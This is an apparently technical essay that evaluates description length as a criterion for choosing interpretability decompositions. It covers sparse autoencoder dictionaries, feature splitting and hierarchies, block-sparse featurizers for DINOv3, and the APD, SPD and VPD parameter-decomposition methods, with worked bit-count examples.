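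One remedy is to include the dictionary in the description length. A million entries of 768 numbers take about 5.4 billion bits at 7 bits per number. Over a million tokens, this adds 5,376 bits per token and brings the total to 5,403, slightly more than sending the raw activations would take. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every new token needs a new entry.

The SAE's dictionary also has a cost, but it is fixed. At 7 bits per number, its 25,000 entries take

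25,000 × 768 × 7 ≈ 134 million bits

or about 154 million with a bit for each sign. What this adds to the description depends on how many tokens share it:

| Tokens described | Dictionary, bits per token | Total with the SAE's 1,405 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13,440 | 14,845 |
| 34,000 | 3,953 | 5,358 |
| 1 million | 134 | 1,539 |
| 300 million | 0.45 | 1,405 |

According to the published figures, the SAE description, including the dictionary, becomes shorter than the raw activations at about 34,000 tokens. Over the 300 million tokens of the training set, the dictionary adds less than half a bit per token, so leaving it out of the description length makes almost no difference.

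Another remedy is to measure the error on new text, where the activations will not exactly match any of the million recorded vectors and the closest one will probably be too far away to meet the tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend test data only for small datasets, but anyone who leaves the dictionary out of the total needs new data for a dataset of any size. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, leave it out on principle. In their version of the protocol, sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance, so its weights are "shared infrastructure" and add nothing to the total. That is reasonable for a communication channel but harder to defend when the dictionary is itself the explanation, since a reader has to learn what the latents mean.

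Measuring error on new text exposes memorisation, but it doesn't penalise a dictionary that generalises well and is needlessly large. Including the dictionary in the description length penalises both memorisation and needless size, although the penalty for size is tiny when there is plenty of data. Over 300 million tokens, doubling the SAE's dictionary adds 0.45 bits per token for the extra entries. Most of the increase comes from the latents' longer names, which add another 65 bits per token to the bound, one for each active latent.

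Fel and colleagues apply both remedies. They study an image model, DINOv3, and their parts can be blocks of several directions, with an ordinary SAE as the case of one direction per block. Their description length has four terms:

L = L(which parts are active) + L(their activations) + L(remaining error) + L(dictionary)/N

N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. The error term is estimated on data held out of training. Because the description length includes the remaining error, the candidates don't all have to be trained to exactly the same accuracy. If a candidate reconstructs badly, the corrections needed to bring it to the common tolerance are added to its description length.

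The number of bits used for each dictionary entry is also a choice. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle*, had already added up the lengths of the errors, the coefficients and the dictionary. They use log₂ n bits for each number in a dictionary learned from n samples, on the grounds that more data justify finer precision. Fel and colleagues use about half as many. For the GPT-2 dictionary and a million tokens, these rules give about 383 million and 191 million bits, compared with 134 million at a flat 7 bits per entry. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about two-part codes for whole networks, where the model's description length depends on the assumed distribution over the weights. The two rules and the flat 7 bits all exclude the memorised dictionary, and over 300 million tokens none of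 them adds more than about 2 bits per token.

### Splitting two features

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Sometimes this reveals a real distinction, but Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite an SAE with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. They argue that description length can limit such splitting. Their evidence is the toy case with features A and B, where the unsplit dictionary is {a, b} and the split one is {a, b, c}, with c = a + b.

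Suppose that each feature is present on 10% of inputs. Write H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p. With separate codes, the unsplit dictionary costs

H(0.1) + H(0.1) = 0.469 + 0.469 = 0.938 bits

however often the features coincide. The cost of the split dictionary does depend on that. If the features are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs, so c is active 1% of the time and a and b are each active 9% of the time. The cost is

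H(0.09) + H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits

If they occur together on 8% of inputs, a and b are each active only 2% of the time, and the cost falls to

H(0.02) + H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits

| | Together on 1% of inputs | Together on 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| L0, unsplit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0, split | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Separate codes, unsplit | 0.938 bits | 0.938 bits |
| Separate codes, split | 0.954 bits | 0.685 bits |
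| Joint code, either dictionary | 0.938 bits | 0.680 bits |

Splitting gives a lower L0 in both cases. It gives a shorter description only once the features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, or two and a half times as often as expected by chance. Including the extra dictionary entry in the description length only increases the number of tokens needed before splitting shortens the total. In GPT-2, an entry takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number. At 8% co-occurrence, the split saves 0.253 bits per token, so it offsets the entry after about 21,000 tokens. If the sender instead tells the receiver that c is the sum of a and b, naming the two directions takes only about 30 bits, which the split offsets almost immediately.

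The preference comes from coding each latent separately, as the last row of the table shows. A joint code instead gives one string of bits to each complete pattern of active latents. Both dictionaries have four patterns, for neither feature, A alone, B alone and both, with the same probabilities. At 8% co-occurrence these are 0.88, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, with an entropy of 0.680 bits. The receiver can convert either dictionary's latents into the other's without further information, so under a joint code the total lengths can differ only by the bits needed to describe the dictionaries themselves. The unsplit dictionary needs 0.253 more bits under separate codes because those codes do not account for a and b usually firing together.

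Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2015), in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*, explain the general principle. The extra cost of encoding variables separately is their total correlation:

C = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂) + … − H(Y₁, Y₂, …)

Here the last term is the joint entropy. The total correlation is zero only when the variables are independent. A reversible change of representation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so minimising the sum of separate entropies also minimises the total correlation. Painsky and colleagues trace this idea to Horace Barlow's 1989 work on minimally redundant representations. Among SAEs that carry the same information, the entropy criterion therefore selects the one whose latents are closest to statistically independent.

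Whether A and B are independent depends on the text as well as the network. Suppose A and B occur together on 1% of inputs in a collection of news articles and 8% in a collection of legal documents. The unsplit dictionary would score better under the criterion for the news and the split one for the legal documents, even though the network's weights are the same. This result may be useful for describing the network's activity on a particular kind of text, but not for finding out which units later layers use.

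Mencattini and colleagues reach a different rule for when to merge features, because they limit the number of latents and minimise reconstruction error rather than description length. In one of their cases, a dictionary has only two latents for three concepts, and both may be active at once. Replacing the latent for concept j with one for "i and j" lowers the error exactly when j occurs with i more often than without it. This can happen even if i and j are independent. If i is present on 60% of inputs, independently of j, then 60% of j's occurrences are with i, so merging lowers the error. Under separate codes with exact reconstruction, by contrast, splitting two independent features can never shorten the description, because the description length without splitting already equals the joint entropy.

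More than one dictionary can minimize the entropy criterion, even when the latents are binary and encoded separately. Painsky and colleagues note that inverting a variable leaves the minimum unchanged, since H(p) = H(1 − p). In the toy case, an SAE with a constant offset of a + b could use the directions −a and −b and activate them when the features are absent. It would reconstruct every vector exactly and need the same 0.938 bits, but its L0 would be 1.8 instead of 0.2. The bound would be higher for this SAE because it adds bits for every active latent. The entropy version would also be higher if the latents had varying strengths that took extra bits to send.

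### Animals and birds

Ayonrinde and colleagues' second example is a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, and an SAE can represent this in two ways. A flat dictionary has one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which never fire together. A hierarchical dictionary has a latent for animals and a latent for birds that can fire only if the animal latent does. For the hierarchy, the sender first transmits whether "animal" is active and transmits "bird" only if it is. The two description lengths are

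flat: H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B)

hierarchical: H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B / p_A)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of an animal and of a bird. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds, the flat dictionary costs 0.573 bits and the hierarchical one 0.569. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy always takes fewer bits, although its L0 is higher. They give that L0 as the probability of an animal plus the probability that an animal is a bird, which would be 0.6 here. The second term should be the overall probability of a bird, so the L0 is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the flat dictionary.

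The comparison gives each dictionary a different kind of code. The hierarchy gets a conditional code, in which the cost of one latent depends on another, while the flat dictionary has to encode its latents separately. Applying both codes to both dictionaries changes the result:

| Dictionary | Separate codes | Conditional code |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (birds, other animals) | 0.573 bits | 0.569 bits |
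| Hierarchical (animals, birds) | 0.755 bits | 0.569 bits |

For the flat dictionary, the conditional code transmits "bird" first and "other animal" only if there is no bird. Both dictionaries then have the same description length, the joint entropy of the three possibilities. If both dictionaries instead code each latent separately, the hierarchy is clearly worse, because its two latents are strongly dependent. The hierarchy's advantage therefore comes entirely from the conditional code.

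Ayonrinde and colleagues treat hierarchies differently because each latent in a tree has only one path to the top, so a person can understand the whole tree as a single feature with several dimensions, and the trees remain separate from one another. This is a reasonable account of how people might read the dictionary, but someone who can read "animal, and specifically a bird" as a unit can presumably also read "a bird, or else some other animal" as one. Fel and colleagues make a similar allowance for blocks, since naming one block activates all its directions at once, while in an ordinary SAE each direction must be named separately. In both cases the researcher decides in advance which latents may share a code, and that decision favours dictionaries with the matching structure.

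Giving every candidate an unrestricted joint code would remove this bias, but it isn't practical for a real SAE. *The Information Sieve* notes that the number of samples needed to estimate a joint entropy may grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 latents. An unrestricted code would also make the criterion much less able to distinguish between candidates, because two dictionaries whose latents determine each other would differ only in the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

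## Choosing dictionary size and shape by shortest description

Description length is useful for choosing a dictionary only if the dictionary that gives the shortest description is a good one. Researchers can check this on synthetic data, where they know how many parts there are, but it is harder to check on real images and language models, where nobody knows the right answer.

### Data with a known number of factors

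Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of preliminary notes, describes one experiment of this kind. The researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature and could not tell how many dictionary entries would capture every feature without splitting some of them. They hoped to solve both problems by defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations".

A factorization expresses the table of activations as a product, A = SD, where D is the dictionary and S records how strongly each dictionary entry is active in each activation vector. To measure simplicity, the researchers sorted the numbers in S and D into separate histograms with 100 bins each. Each number takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the fraction of its table's numbers that fall in the same bin. The sum over S and D is the "total information". A larger dictionary adds bits to D, but it can make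 S sparser and so reduce the bits S needs.

For the test, Anthropic generated sparse vectors from a known number of factors and projected them randomly into 32 dimensions. They ran a dictionary-learning algorithm with various dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted each solution's error against its total information. The solutions "bounced" when the dictionary had as many entries as there were true factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best combinations of low error and low information, and matched the true factors most closely. Anthropic added that such bounces in real data would seem like "significant evidence that there are 'real features' to be found".

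A later theorem helps explain why a dictionary that is too small does badly. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K feature directions from a well-behaved dictionary of M, and that the features occur in every such combination with freely varying strengths. They prove that a dictionary with fewer than M entries can then describe every vector exactly only if it uses at least 2K entries for some vectors. A dictionary of any size needs at least K entries for some vectors.

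This result does not apply to the toy dictionary {a, b, c} because its features A and B are either present or absent. If their strengths varied freely, c could replace a and b only when the two were equally strong. But the theorem does not guarantee a bounce, because it limits the largest number of active entries under exact reconstruction, whereas total information is the sum of bits over all the vectors, and the plot allows for error.

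The penalty for too large a dictionary is milder. Suppose 3 of 64 factors are active in each vector. Under the histogram code, recording which ones are active takes about 17.5 bits per vector with a dictionary of 64 entries and 20.5 bits with 128. The entropy formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues would add no bits for extra entries that are never active, because it gives each latent its own code and a latent that is always zero has no entropy.

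Whether a bounce appears also depends on how well the training works. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested SAEs on toy data with a constant offset and got no bounce until they added a learned offset to the SAE. So even when a correct number of factors exists, the bounce can be missing because the SAE fits the data badly.

### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a minimum in real data, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They trained the SAEs on the images themselves, so the experiment tests the criterion without decomposing a network. They chose combinations of dictionary size and L0 that all gave a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each non-zero activation to about 5 bits changed this error by only about 0.0001.

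An SAE of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs with more active latents learned small fragments of digits, or diffuse patterns like principal components. Wider and sparser SAEs learned shapes close to whole digits, much like memorised examples.

The minimum comes from a trade-off between the bits that record the active latents' strengths, about 5 per latent, and the bits that identify which latents are active. Under the entropy formula, identifying an active latent takes more than 5 bits if it is active on fewer than about 8% of images. Most of the bits record strengths in narrow SAEs, which have many active latents, and identify latents in wide ones.

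Ayonrinde and colleagues describe this as a bounce similar to the one in the synthetic data. It is weaker evidence than the synthetic result because no one knows the true number of parts in a handwritten digit. They judged the result by looking at a sample of latents, and strokes are an appealing answer partly because people write digits in strokes.

The result also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which matter more here than for a language model. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a dictionary entry takes 3,920 bits at 5 bits per number. Spread over the 60,000 training images, 1,000 entries add about 65 bits per image, compared with about 300 bits for 20 active latents from a dictionary of that size, by the approximate bound. Including the dictionary would move the minimum towards narrower SAEs.

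Finding the minimum requires training many SAEs, which Ayonrinde and colleagues name as a limitation. They noticed a possible shortcut but did not test it systematically. The description started to lengthen at about the width where the number of dead latents, which are never active, started to rise.

### A negative result on a language model

Bricken and colleagues tried the idea on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They had hoped to define the best SAE as the one that minimises "the total information of the autoencoder and the data", but this total did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and low reconstruction error could have lower total information than sparser runs with higher error.

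They therefore gave up on a single score and instead inspected latents by hand, checked how often latents were active, measured reconstruction error, and tested their methods on toy models with known answers.

One possible explanation is that the bits needed to correct errors outweighed the bits needed for the latents. Suppose that two SAEs each have 4,096 latents and use 7 bits per activation. One has an L0 of 20 and leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and the other has an L0 of 120 and leaves 1%. If the errors are bell-shaped and equally large for all 512 neurons, the totals depend on how precisely the sender must correct them:

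| Bits per token | L0 of 20, 40% error | L0 of 120, 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents and their strengths | 319 | 1,617 |
| Total, with errors corrected to 1% of the variance | 1,681 | 1,617 |
| Total, with errors corrected to 20% of the variance | 575 | 1,617 |

The denser SAE has the shorter description when corrections are precise, but the sparser one's is clearly shorter at a tolerance of 20%. That tolerance would allow coarser rounding of the denser SAE's activations, but just identifying its 120 active latents takes 777 bits. A researcher who minimises total information without choosing a tolerance on independent grounds may therefore be selecting mainly for accurate reconstruction.

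Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only SAEs that meet the same tolerance. The negative result is therefore weaker evidence against their version of the criterion. But their language-model example used only one SAE, so it did not test whether the criterion picks a good one.

The SAEs may also all have been too small. As Bricken and colleagues increased the dictionary size, they kept finding more latents, including rarer ones, which suggested that they had not found all of the model's features. If the model has more than 131,072 features, no bounce would appear in the range they tested.

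More seriously, the shortest description may not be the most readable one. Mencattini and colleagues study this using artificial data with known concepts. In one experiment, an SAE had three latents for four equally common concepts and could use two at a time. Each latent initially represented one concept almost exclusively, but training rotated the latents into mixtures of concepts because that reduced the error.

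They also prove that requiring purer latents can never lower the smallest L0 achievable at a given error, which is true of any added requirement because it only removes candidates. A more informative result holds under simplifying assumptions: if the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, a pure SAE needs a higher L0 to match its error. This result does not transfer directly to total bits, because L0 ignores the size of the dictionary and the bits needed to identify each latent. It shows that compression and readability can conflict, but not that they did in the one-layer language model.

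Evidence from larger models is mixed. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs for Google's Gemma model in which one was at least as good as the other on both L0 and reconstruction error, and better on at least one. For one common type of SAE, a language model rated the better SAE as more interpretable in 89% of these pairs. This is consistent with the expectation that short descriptions are readable.

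Mencattini and colleagues instead conclude that the rating is unreliable, because their theory predicts that looser limits on L0 and error allow purer latents. But the theory describes the purest SAE possible within those limits, and a trained SAE may be much less pure. The pairs therefore don't refute the theory or show that the rating is wrong.

### Blocks of directions in a vision model

Description length can also help choose the shape of the parts. Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers are dictionaries whose parts are blocks of directions. An active block can contribute any combination of its directions, so it records both how strongly the part is present and where the input lies within a small region.

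They trained 288 such dictionaries on the final layer of the image model DINOv3, with block sizes from 1 to 32. Reconstruction improved with larger blocks, more blocks, or more active blocks, so choosing by reconstruction error alone would always mean choosing the largest candidate.

To set a tolerance, they degraded the activations by rounding them and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until about 20% of the variance was gone, which gave a tolerance of 0.2. Depth estimation needed a stricter tolerance of about 0.1. This method bases the tolerance on how useful the activations remain, although the value still depends on the task.

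With Fel and colleagues' four-part code, block sizes of 2 to 4 gave the shortest descriptions at this tolerance, and the best size fell somewhat as the number of blocks grew. These figures are for a design in which the directions within a block are perpendicular and the same directions are used for encoding and decoding. Without those restrictions, the best sizes were 1 to 3, where a block of size 1 is a single direction. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and the grid of sizes is coarse, so they trust the general advantage of moderate blocks more than any particular size.

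Some of this advantage comes from the code. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of directions has 24,576 latents, and identifying 48 active ones takes about 497 bits. If the SAE's latents always fired in the same groups of three, identifying the active groups would also take only about 164 bits, but the code used here identifies each SAE latent individually.

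But the code alone cannot produce the whole advantage. If the activations did not fit into a few small blocks, describing them that way would leave larger errors, and correcting those errors would take as many bits as the blocks had saved. The result is therefore some evidence that DINOv3's activations have multidimensional structure, but it does not show that later computation uses each block as a unit.

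The comparison also favours blocks because the dictionaries of single directions had at most 64 active directions, while some of the block dictionaries had up to 384. A fuller test would include SAEs with as many active directions as the block dictionaries, although those SAEs would need many more bits to identify their latents.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. By a measure called stable rank, the average settled near three even when each block had 16 directions available, and they conclude that the model's features are roughly three-dimensional on average. But by effective rank, another of their measures, which gives more weight to weak directions, blocks of size 16 in the two designs described above use about ten dimensions.

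The best support for blocks comes from a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at different orientations. Researchers already knew a good deal about these neurons. Each neuron or SAE latent covers a slice of the range of orientations, while a single block covers the full circle. Orientation is continuous, so one block with an internal position describes it more naturally than a dozen separate detectors.

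Fel and colleagues suspect, however, that blocks would be a poor match for language or video if applied directly. They recommend fitting the shape of the parts to the structure of the activations.

### Charging for each dictionary entry

The experiments so far train many dictionaries and compare them afterwards. A penalty on the number of entries in use can instead reduce the dictionary during training. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, minimise

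squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all activations) + λ₂ × (sum of each entry's largest activation)

The last term penalizes each entry according to its strongest use anywhere in the data, so using the entry again at the same strength or less adds nothing. The dictionary's share of a description length is similar, because the sender transmits the dictionary only once. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) tests a similar penalty and explicitly equates using fewer entries with a shorter description.

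Zhao and colleagues tested the method on small patches of photographs, each with 64 pixels, starting with 128 dictionary entries. In a comparison on 2,000 training patches, their method used the fewest entries and had the lowest error:

| Method | Entries used | Root-mean-square error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, an older dictionary-learning method | 20 | 0.152 | 661 seconds |
| SAE with a JumpReLU activation function | 61 | 0.104 | 3 seconds |
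| Zhao and colleagues | 19 | 0.099 | 44 seconds |

The penalty appears to help accuracy as well as size. In a separate test, removing it raised the error from 0.099 to 0.112. But 19 entries are fewer than the 64 pixels in a patch, so the experiment gives little evidence about superposition, where there are more features than dimensions.

The penalty also only roughly approximates bits. An entry whose largest activation is 0.1 is penalized a tenth as much as one that reaches 1, although both take the same space to store. Relative to total activation, the penalty is heaviest for rare entries, because an entry active on a single input is penalized as much as one equally active on 1,000 inputs.

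Zhao and colleagues think entries that activate only occasionally or weakly probably reflect noise. In a language model, rare latents may be either noise or real features. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. In some SAEs they also found a cluster of latents active on about one token in 10 million, almost none of which were interpretable.

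Penalizing each latent by the number of bits needed to store its dictionary entry would do little to remove that cluster. At 7 bits per number, an entry for the 512 neurons takes 3,584 bits. A latent active on one token in 10 million is still active about 800 times in 8 billion tokens, so it needs to save only about 4.5 bits per use to offset its entry. To remove such latents reliably, a researcher would probably need a penalty larger than the actual number of bits, and would have to justify it on grounds other than description length.

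### Later tests on language

Later work on language has not repeated the 2023 test with a better code. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors, but they did not use total bits to select a size. They use "description length" to mean the largest number of features active on one input, which is closer to L0 than to a count of bits.

They argue that, with a suitable sparsity setting, larger SAEs recover more of the same underlying features, starting with the most common. They found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in all the larger SAEs they tested. If they are right, the entries in a small dictionary can be correct even if the dictionary is missing others. Total bits might then show no bounce until the dictionary is large enough to hold all the features, and Peng and colleagues think the number of features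 is probably very large.

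## Scoring a decomposition of the weights

A decomposition of the weights needs a different description length from one that measures how compactly the parts reproduce activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed one, along with a method for minimizing it called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). This description length depends on how many parameter components matter on an input and how simple each one is. A separate penalty enforces parameter faithfulness, the requirement that the components add up to the network's weights.

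### The length of one input's description

For each input, the description lists which components affected the output and how strongly. The strength is the component's attribution, an estimate of how much the output would change without it. Suppose there are C components, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, and each attribution takes α bits. Listing every attribution takes Cα bits. If most of them are zero, it is shorter to list only the nonzero ones, using log₂ C bits to name each component and α bits for its attribution. The length of this shorter list has the same form as the approximate bound that Ayonrinde and colleagues use for SAE latents.

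Some components may need more than one rank-one piece. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, and Braun and colleagues treat a rank-two component as two rank-one pieces that are always active together. As separate components, the two pieces take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits whenever they are active. As one component they take log₂ C + 2α bits, because a single index names both. The general formula for an input x is

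L(x) = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)

where the rank is the total over all the matrices that the component spans. With C = 10,000 and α = 7, an active rank-one component takes 20.3 bits and an active rank-two component takes 27.3, compared with 40.6 for two separate rank-one components.

The formula doesn't count the bits needed to specify the weights in each component, so the sender and receiver must already share the components, as they share the dictionary in the SAE procedure.

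### When two components become one

Pieces that are always active together clearly belong in one component under this formula. To see what happens when they are only sometimes active together, take two rank-one components that are active equally often, and let q be the fraction of one's active inputs on which the other is active too. For every input on which the first is active, the separate components take 2(log₂ C + α) bits on average. A merged component has to be active whenever either piece is, which happens 2 − q times as often as one piece alone, and it takes log₂ C + 2α bits each time. Merging therefore gives a shorter description when

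(2 − q)(log₂ C + 2α) < 2(log₂ C + α)

which simplifies to

q > 2α / (2α + log₂ C)

| | C = 100 | C = 10,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for q at α = 7 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Threshold for q at α = 16 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

In a network with 10,000 components, two pieces that are active together 60% of the time form one component if attributions have 7 bits of precision and two components if they have 16. As this precision, α, grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. At α = 0, all the components merge into one, which is the original network. Braun and colleagues call α a hyperparameter that controls the "resolution" of the decomposition. In the SAE procedure, the error tolerance determines how coarsely to round the activations, but APD has no similar rule for α, so the number of parts depends on the value the researcher chooses.

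Whether two components merge also depends on how many components the network has. At α = 7, the same pair stays separate among 100 components but merges among 10,000, because each index is longer when there are more components, so sharing one saves more.

The way the code names components matters even more. The formula gives every active component its own full index, even when another component's activity makes that index easy to guess. Suppose the code instead used one index for the pair, followed by the shortest possible label for "first", "second" or "both". Merging the pair could then save only the label, which takes at most 1.6 bits on average. At α = 7, whatever the value of C, merging would shorten the description only if the two components were active together about 98% of the time. Most of the formula's tendency to merge components therefore comes from coding them separately, as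 it did for split features in SAEs.

### From bits to a trainable loss

Training can't minimise this length directly because the number of active components and the rank are whole numbers, so they don't vary smoothly with the weights. APD minimises three losses instead.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.

For the minimality loss, APD runs the original network on an input and uses gradients to estimate each component's attribution, which is how fast the output changes as the weights move along that component. It then runs the network with only the k components that have the largest attributions and penalises any difference from the original output. In some experiments it also compares intermediate activations, since different computations can produce the same output. The researcher sets k beforehand, so the loss improves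 how well a fixed number of components reproduces the network's behaviour but does not search for the smallest number that would be enough. In practice, k limits the average number of components per input across a batch.

The simplicity loss is a proxy for the rank. It raises each singular value of the active components' matrices to a power p below 1 and adds up the results. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its input along different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. With p = ½, two singular values of 4 contribute 2 + 2 = 4, while a single singular value of 8 contributes only about 2.8, so the loss rewards putting the same total into fewer directions. But the loss also depends on the size of the singular values. A rank-one matrix with a singular value of 16 contributes 4, as much as the rank-two matrix above. Halving every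 weight in a component lowers its loss by 29% and leaves its rank unchanged, so the loss pushes training toward components that are too small.

In the combined loss, log₂ C and α become adjustable weights on the minimality and simplicity terms. The loss is no longer a number of bits, and a decomposition with a lower loss doesn't necessarily have a shorter description.

### Three toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose components they could work out in advance. The simplest network compresses several features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When only one feature is present, the network uses only that feature's column of W. The expected components are therefore copies of W with all but one column set to zero. Each has rank one, and together they add up to W. Standard matrix factorizations, such as singular value decomposition,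 cannot find these components because they give at most as many pieces as the rank of W, which is two for five features in two dimensions.

APD found the expected columns. The average cosine similarity between a true column and its closest match was 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten, where 1 means the same direction. But the matching columns were only 89% and 94% as long as the true ones. Braun and colleagues suspect this shrinkage comes from a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses.

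Another network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form y = x + ReLU(x), each with its own input. Several neurons contribute to each function. APD started with 130 components because some become permanently inactive during training. It learned one component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons for its function as the original network did. Some components also partly computed a second function.

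In the third network, the 50 neurons are split equally between two layers, so each function is spread across both. APD again found components that matched individual functions and spanned the two layers, though more of them combined two functions.

These results required careful tuning. For the network with five features in two dimensions, APD worked only when it took attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. In the network with 100 functions, one function is active per input on average, and the researchers set k to 1.28. They could choose a suitable value because they had generated the data, but nobody would know the right value for a language model.

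Braun and colleagues also wrote a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, with ten neurons for each. The correct decomposition is least in doubt for this network, but APD was especially hard to train on it. Small changes in settings led to very different results, and the published example, which they describe as cherry-picked from many runs, still assigns some weights to the wrong component. Training may have missed the decomposition with the shortest description, so these failures don't show that the criterion is wrong, but they do mean that a researcher can't assume an APD result is the best available.

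### Random masks in place of attributions

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced SPD, a method that is more stable and needs less compute. To save memory, SPD learns rank-one subcomponents instead of whole components, and a later step groups them.

SPD also drops k and the gradient attributions. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. It can therefore remove any fraction of a subcomponent with g = 0, but at most 5% of one with g = 0.95. Another penalty pushes g towards zero, so that it stays high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output. Because the random numbers are independent, training tries many combinations of removals.

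Fixing the rank also removes α from the training problem. Every active subcomponent now takes the same log₂ C + α bits, so for a given C the shortest description is the one with the fewest active subcomponents, whatever α is. SPD has no need for the simplicity loss either, and the shrinkage almost disappeared:

| Toy network | Cosine similarity, APD | Relative length, APD | Cosine similarity, SPD | Relative length, SPD |
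|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD also succeeded on networks where APD failed. One of them inserts an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the network with two dimensions. A transcoder could keep splitting such a layer into ever narrower latents. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the matrix but used only two, the fewest that can add up to it. SPD also decomposed a three-layer version of the network with distributed functions, though results on the networks with several layers varied with the random starting point.

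For the network with 100 functions, SPD and APD both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into one piece per function, but their results differ for the matrix that reads from the neurons. APD split that matrix into about 100 pieces too, which Braun and colleagues counted as a success. SPD found 50 subcomponents there that are active together whichever function the network computes, so they appear to form a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that APD's result was wrong because k was poorly chosen. As evidence, they point out that SPD's components match the original network's use of its neurons more closely and do not also partly compute a second function.

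Judged by description length alone, APD's answer would have been better. Counting only this matrix, with about 100 components and α = 7, one active rank-one piece takes about 14 bits, while a component of rank 50 takes about 357. The argument against the 100 pieces is that they reproduce the network less accurately. SPD also produced roughly 100 pieces when the penalty on causal importance was too strong, and the reconstruction error rose. A researcher who tolerates more reconstruction error could therefore accept the split that Bushnaq and colleagues reject.

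They argue that in an ideal case the strength of the penalty would not matter, because any positive value would make the desired decomposition the best one. The ideal case requires training without noise, unlimited numerical precision, and unused mechanisms that have no effect at all on the output. Networks with superposition do not meet the last condition, because their features interfere slightly with one another.

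### Five losses for a language model

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the method behind the decomposed language model with 67 million weights. It keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importances, but a single larger network now predicts all the importances together. The training loss has five terms:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
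|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks the most damaging removals it can find | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The total causal importance on each input | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Causal importance again, more heavily for subcomponents that matter often | 0.0001 |
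| Delta | Weights that the subcomponents leave out | 10,000,000 |

VPD includes the adversarial term because random removals seldom produce the worst combination. Only subcomponents that the importance network scores as unimportant can be removed. The delta term applies to the difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. VPD keeps this difference as an extra piece, so the parts always add up exactly to the original weights, and trains it to be small and removable.

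Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by its adversarial reconstruction error and its L0. The total of the five loss terms is not a useful score, because ranking two runs by it would mostly rank them by the size of their leftovers. At the end of training the total was 24.62, and about 24 of that came from the delta term, which has an enormous weight even though the leftover itself is tiny.

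The language model has 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert text to and from vectors. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had some causal importance at each position in the text. Using only the subcomponents that matter at each position raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so the count of 205 depends partly on how much extra loss is accepted.

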